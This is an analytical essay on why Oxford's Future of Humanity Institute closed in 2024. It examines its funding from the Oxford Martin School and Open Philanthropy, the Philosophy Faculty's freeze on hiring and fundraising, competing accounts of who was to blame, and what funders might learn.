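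Sandberg writes that "the most surprising thing is that the institute ever started", and he gives Martin much of the credit. In his account, Martin both funded FHI and advocated for it inside Oxford. Martin also saw the century's dangers as interconnected, which suited researchers who wanted to work across disciplines. The School was also new, still "finding its place" while FHI grew up, and it worked across the divisions between Oxford's faculties and colleges.

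The appendix has photographs of Martin at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks and at a lecture he gave in November 2012 to mark the anniversary of his graduation. FHI's main seminar room was named after him, and according to Ough, staff hung his picture there after he died in 2013. Bostrom told Ough that FHI had "lived up to the spirit of what [Martin] had in mind".

Sandberg's affection for Martin looks genuine, but it also helps his argument, because a patron who understood FHI from the start makes the Faculty's later treatment of it look worse. His history leaves out why the School stopped paying.

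By 2024, FHI's original three-year term had become a joke. Sandberg puts "three-year project" in quotation marks and says FHI did "unexpectedly well" for one. He repeats the joke in a personal essay from the same month, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), and reports a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and restart only if people still need it. Martin's School had built a much stricter version of that rule into its grants. Sandberg thought FHI had closed too early, but he was glad it had not become "pointlessly self-perpetuating".

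### From growth to closure

FHI's funding rose after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The largest new donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter at the time the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Together the two grants were about six times what the School had provided.

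However, the £13.3 million was a maximum. The Oxford Martin School's announcement at the time described a grant of "up to" that amount, with £6 million up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. So up to £7.3 million depended at least partly on FHI's ability to hire. Sandberg says that much of the grant went unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether. An anonymous commenter in an online discussion of Sandberg's report concluded that FHI must have had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That is hard to reconcile with an advance of £6 million, unless Open Philanthropy had paid much of the rest by then or FHI had large reserves from other donors.

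FHI still grew quickly. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, and people were free to set up their own teams. Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, which started in 2017 and studied how societies should manage AI, became the largest team. The Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave young researchers two years to explore.

Administration did not keep up. FHI staff had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, said in the same online discussion that this was the actual number of emails it took him to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

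The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Sandberg attributes it to the Faculty. Ough attributes it to the university, dates it to late that year, and adds that it occasionally eased for a short time after negotiations. Dafoe's team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

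According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

FHI's own employment practices made the freeze much more damaging. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so FHI offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual people. Perhaps 30% of them got an extension. An institute run like this has to keep hiring just to stay the same size. Suppose 40 people are on contracts of up to three years, 30% get an extension, and nobody new arrives. After three years the number left is:

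40 × 0.3 = 12.

Three years from late 2020 is late 2023, when the Faculty decided what to do about the remaining contracts. This calculation is rough, since some senior researchers had been there for over a decade and Dafoe's team left as a group, but it shows how a freeze could empty FHI without anyone being dismissed. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

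### Who was responsible

Sandberg blames the Faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions, but he also has a section on FHI's failures. "We did not invest enough in university politics", he writes, and he says FHI made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take what it said. He also thinks FHI kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are in tension with his list of what made FHI special, which includes giving little weight to organisational politics.

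The university has said very little about the closure. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes a spokesperson who announced the "difficult decision to close" FHI and thanked its researchers but gave no reason. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considers "the best structures" for research.

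Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately given him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. This fits Sandberg's remark about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring, so the two sides seem to agree that the Faculty could not cope with an institute of FHI's size, though they differ over whose fault that was.

Lack of capacity does not explain everything, because if the Faculty had too much work, it should have welcomed a chance to hand FHI to somebody else. FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the physics department. They valued the Oxford connection too much to leave. They suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough does not report the sabotage as fact.

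Bostrom himself gives a cultural explanation for the closure. In a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, he described a "pressure to conform" on an institute whose researchers were mostly not philosophers, followed by "death by bureaucracy". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

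The Faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject itself. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty and said the lab would do big-picture thinking about the future of AI.

Some of the harshest judgments of Bostrom come from people who worked for him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Sandberg calls "very capable", dealt with the Faculty for four years as an FHI administrator before the freeze. In the online discussion, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He expected that the biggest single cause of the outcome was Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship. He also thought FHI had praised administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing the system that made them do so. Flynn saw the same overwork but concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

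Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, made a similar complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the Faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set FHI back by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which began the year before, but it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the years leading up to it. Sandberg does not mention the letter in his two pages on the final years. He writes that "we" neglected the Faculty, while Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh attribute the neglect to Bostrom.

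Ough's reporting suggests that small irritations accumulated on the university's side. The university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and Ough's detailed account includes hardly anything from the people who imposed the freeze.

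In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it. The university suspended him until August, when it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The freeze was by then more than two years old, and Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was in the same Faculty as FHI and studied how to do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. Its website gives no reason. FHI's defenders and critics had both pointed to GPI's survival. Ough, writing in 2025, called it less zany and "more academically legible" than FHI, which implied that a better-behaved institute could last. GPI's closure does not show that the Faculty was hostile to such work, but GPI is no longer good evidence that FHI could have lasted by behaving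 more conventionally.

Oxford does not seem to have explained the decision further in 2025 or 2026. On the available evidence, FHI probably did a lot to damage its relationship with the Faculty while it was small enough to tolerate, and then became a burden as it grew. The freeze was still an extreme response. Ó hÉigeartaigh believed the problems were fixable during his time at FHI, and nobody has explained why the Faculty needed to stop FHI from raising money as well as hiring.

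### Is long-term funding worth more than big funding?

Sandberg's lesson for funders is that long-term money with fewer restrictions on topic is "more valuable than big funding". He reasons that researchers need stability to work on a subject before it becomes fashionable.

FHI's early history partly supports this. Bostrom started the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009 and published it five years later, so no single three-year grant would have covered the work. The School's core grant was about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million, and it kept FHI going when few others would fund the subject. But that support came through extensions, and the uncertainty between them pushed FHI towards less relevant work.

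FHI could not use a very large grant from Open Philanthropy because a freeze prevented it from hiring. The unspent money is therefore weaker support for Sandberg's advice than it looks, since a smaller grant spread over ten years would have run into the same freeze. Sandberg himself also describes the foundation's funding as "generous and unrestricted", so it had one of the qualities he recommends.

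The amount of funding also mattered more than his lesson implies. The later grants let FHI run teams on AI governance and biological risks, train young researchers and pay for doctoral students. It could not have done all that on the School's core grant, even with a patient funder.

A better lesson might be that an institute needs control over its own appointments before either kind of money is much use. Dafoe's team is some evidence for this, as it prospered after it left the university. Sandberg nearly makes this point when he complains that the Faculty's rules made it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, and advises future founders not to insist on credentials.

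He also favors less security for researchers than for institutes, recommending short renewable contracts partly because they put off "careerists". The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the online discussion that such contracts also put off mid-career academics with families, who would have to give up permanent posts. The School had offered FHI three years at a time, and FHI offered its staff much the same terms.

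### Did FHI lose its protection?

Martin, who had spoken up for FHI in Oxford, died in 2013. The School's funding had run out by 2015, which left the Faculty as FHI's only formal home. A reader of Sandberg's account might infer that FHI became vulnerable when it lost its original patron, though Sandberg does not suggest this himself.

The School judged research in much the same way as FHI did. If it had still been funding FHI, it might have argued for FHI's unusual appointments or taken over some of the administration. Martin was also Oxford's most generous modern donor for some years, so a vice-chancellor would presumably have been willing to speak with him.

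The timing is a serious problem for this explanation. FHI's best years came after Martin's death, when it grew to around 40 people, advised governments and won the largest grant in the Faculty's history, all without School funding. The freeze came seven years after he died and about five years after the last School money. If his protection had been restraining the Faculty, trouble would probably have started sooner.

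In 2018 the School's director, Charles Godfray, welcomed the Open Philanthropy grant, and the School said that many FHI researchers still collaborated closely with it. Relations had been difficult earlier, when the School was a more important partner. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that he had "semi-rescued" FHI's relationships with both the School and the Faculty, at least for a time. The School's money had never made FHI independent of the Faculty.

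A donor's support might not have been enough in any case. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, by then a far bigger funder than Martin had been, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well". Martin, a former student and a benefactor of the whole university, might have made the request more tactfully, but the episode does not suggest that Oxford would let a donor settle a dispute inside a faculty.

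FHI may have owed more of its early safety to being small. Sandberg often compared Oxford to a coral reef, full of nooks where odd fish could hide, and wrote that FHI "grew too big for its hole". He also reprints a 2018 poem by Bostrom in which Oxford's inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places" for fragile things to grow. A handful of philosophers with a modest grant did not need much protection, but an institute of 40 people, with several teams and millions of pounds to spend on recruitment, created work for the Faculty every week.

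So the loss of the School probably did not cause the freeze, but it may have left FHI with fewer ways to end it. A funder inside the university with its own administrators would have been an obvious choice to mediate, or even to take FHI in. Ough does not list a return to the School among the rescue plans, though Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, went to work on AI governance there after the closure.
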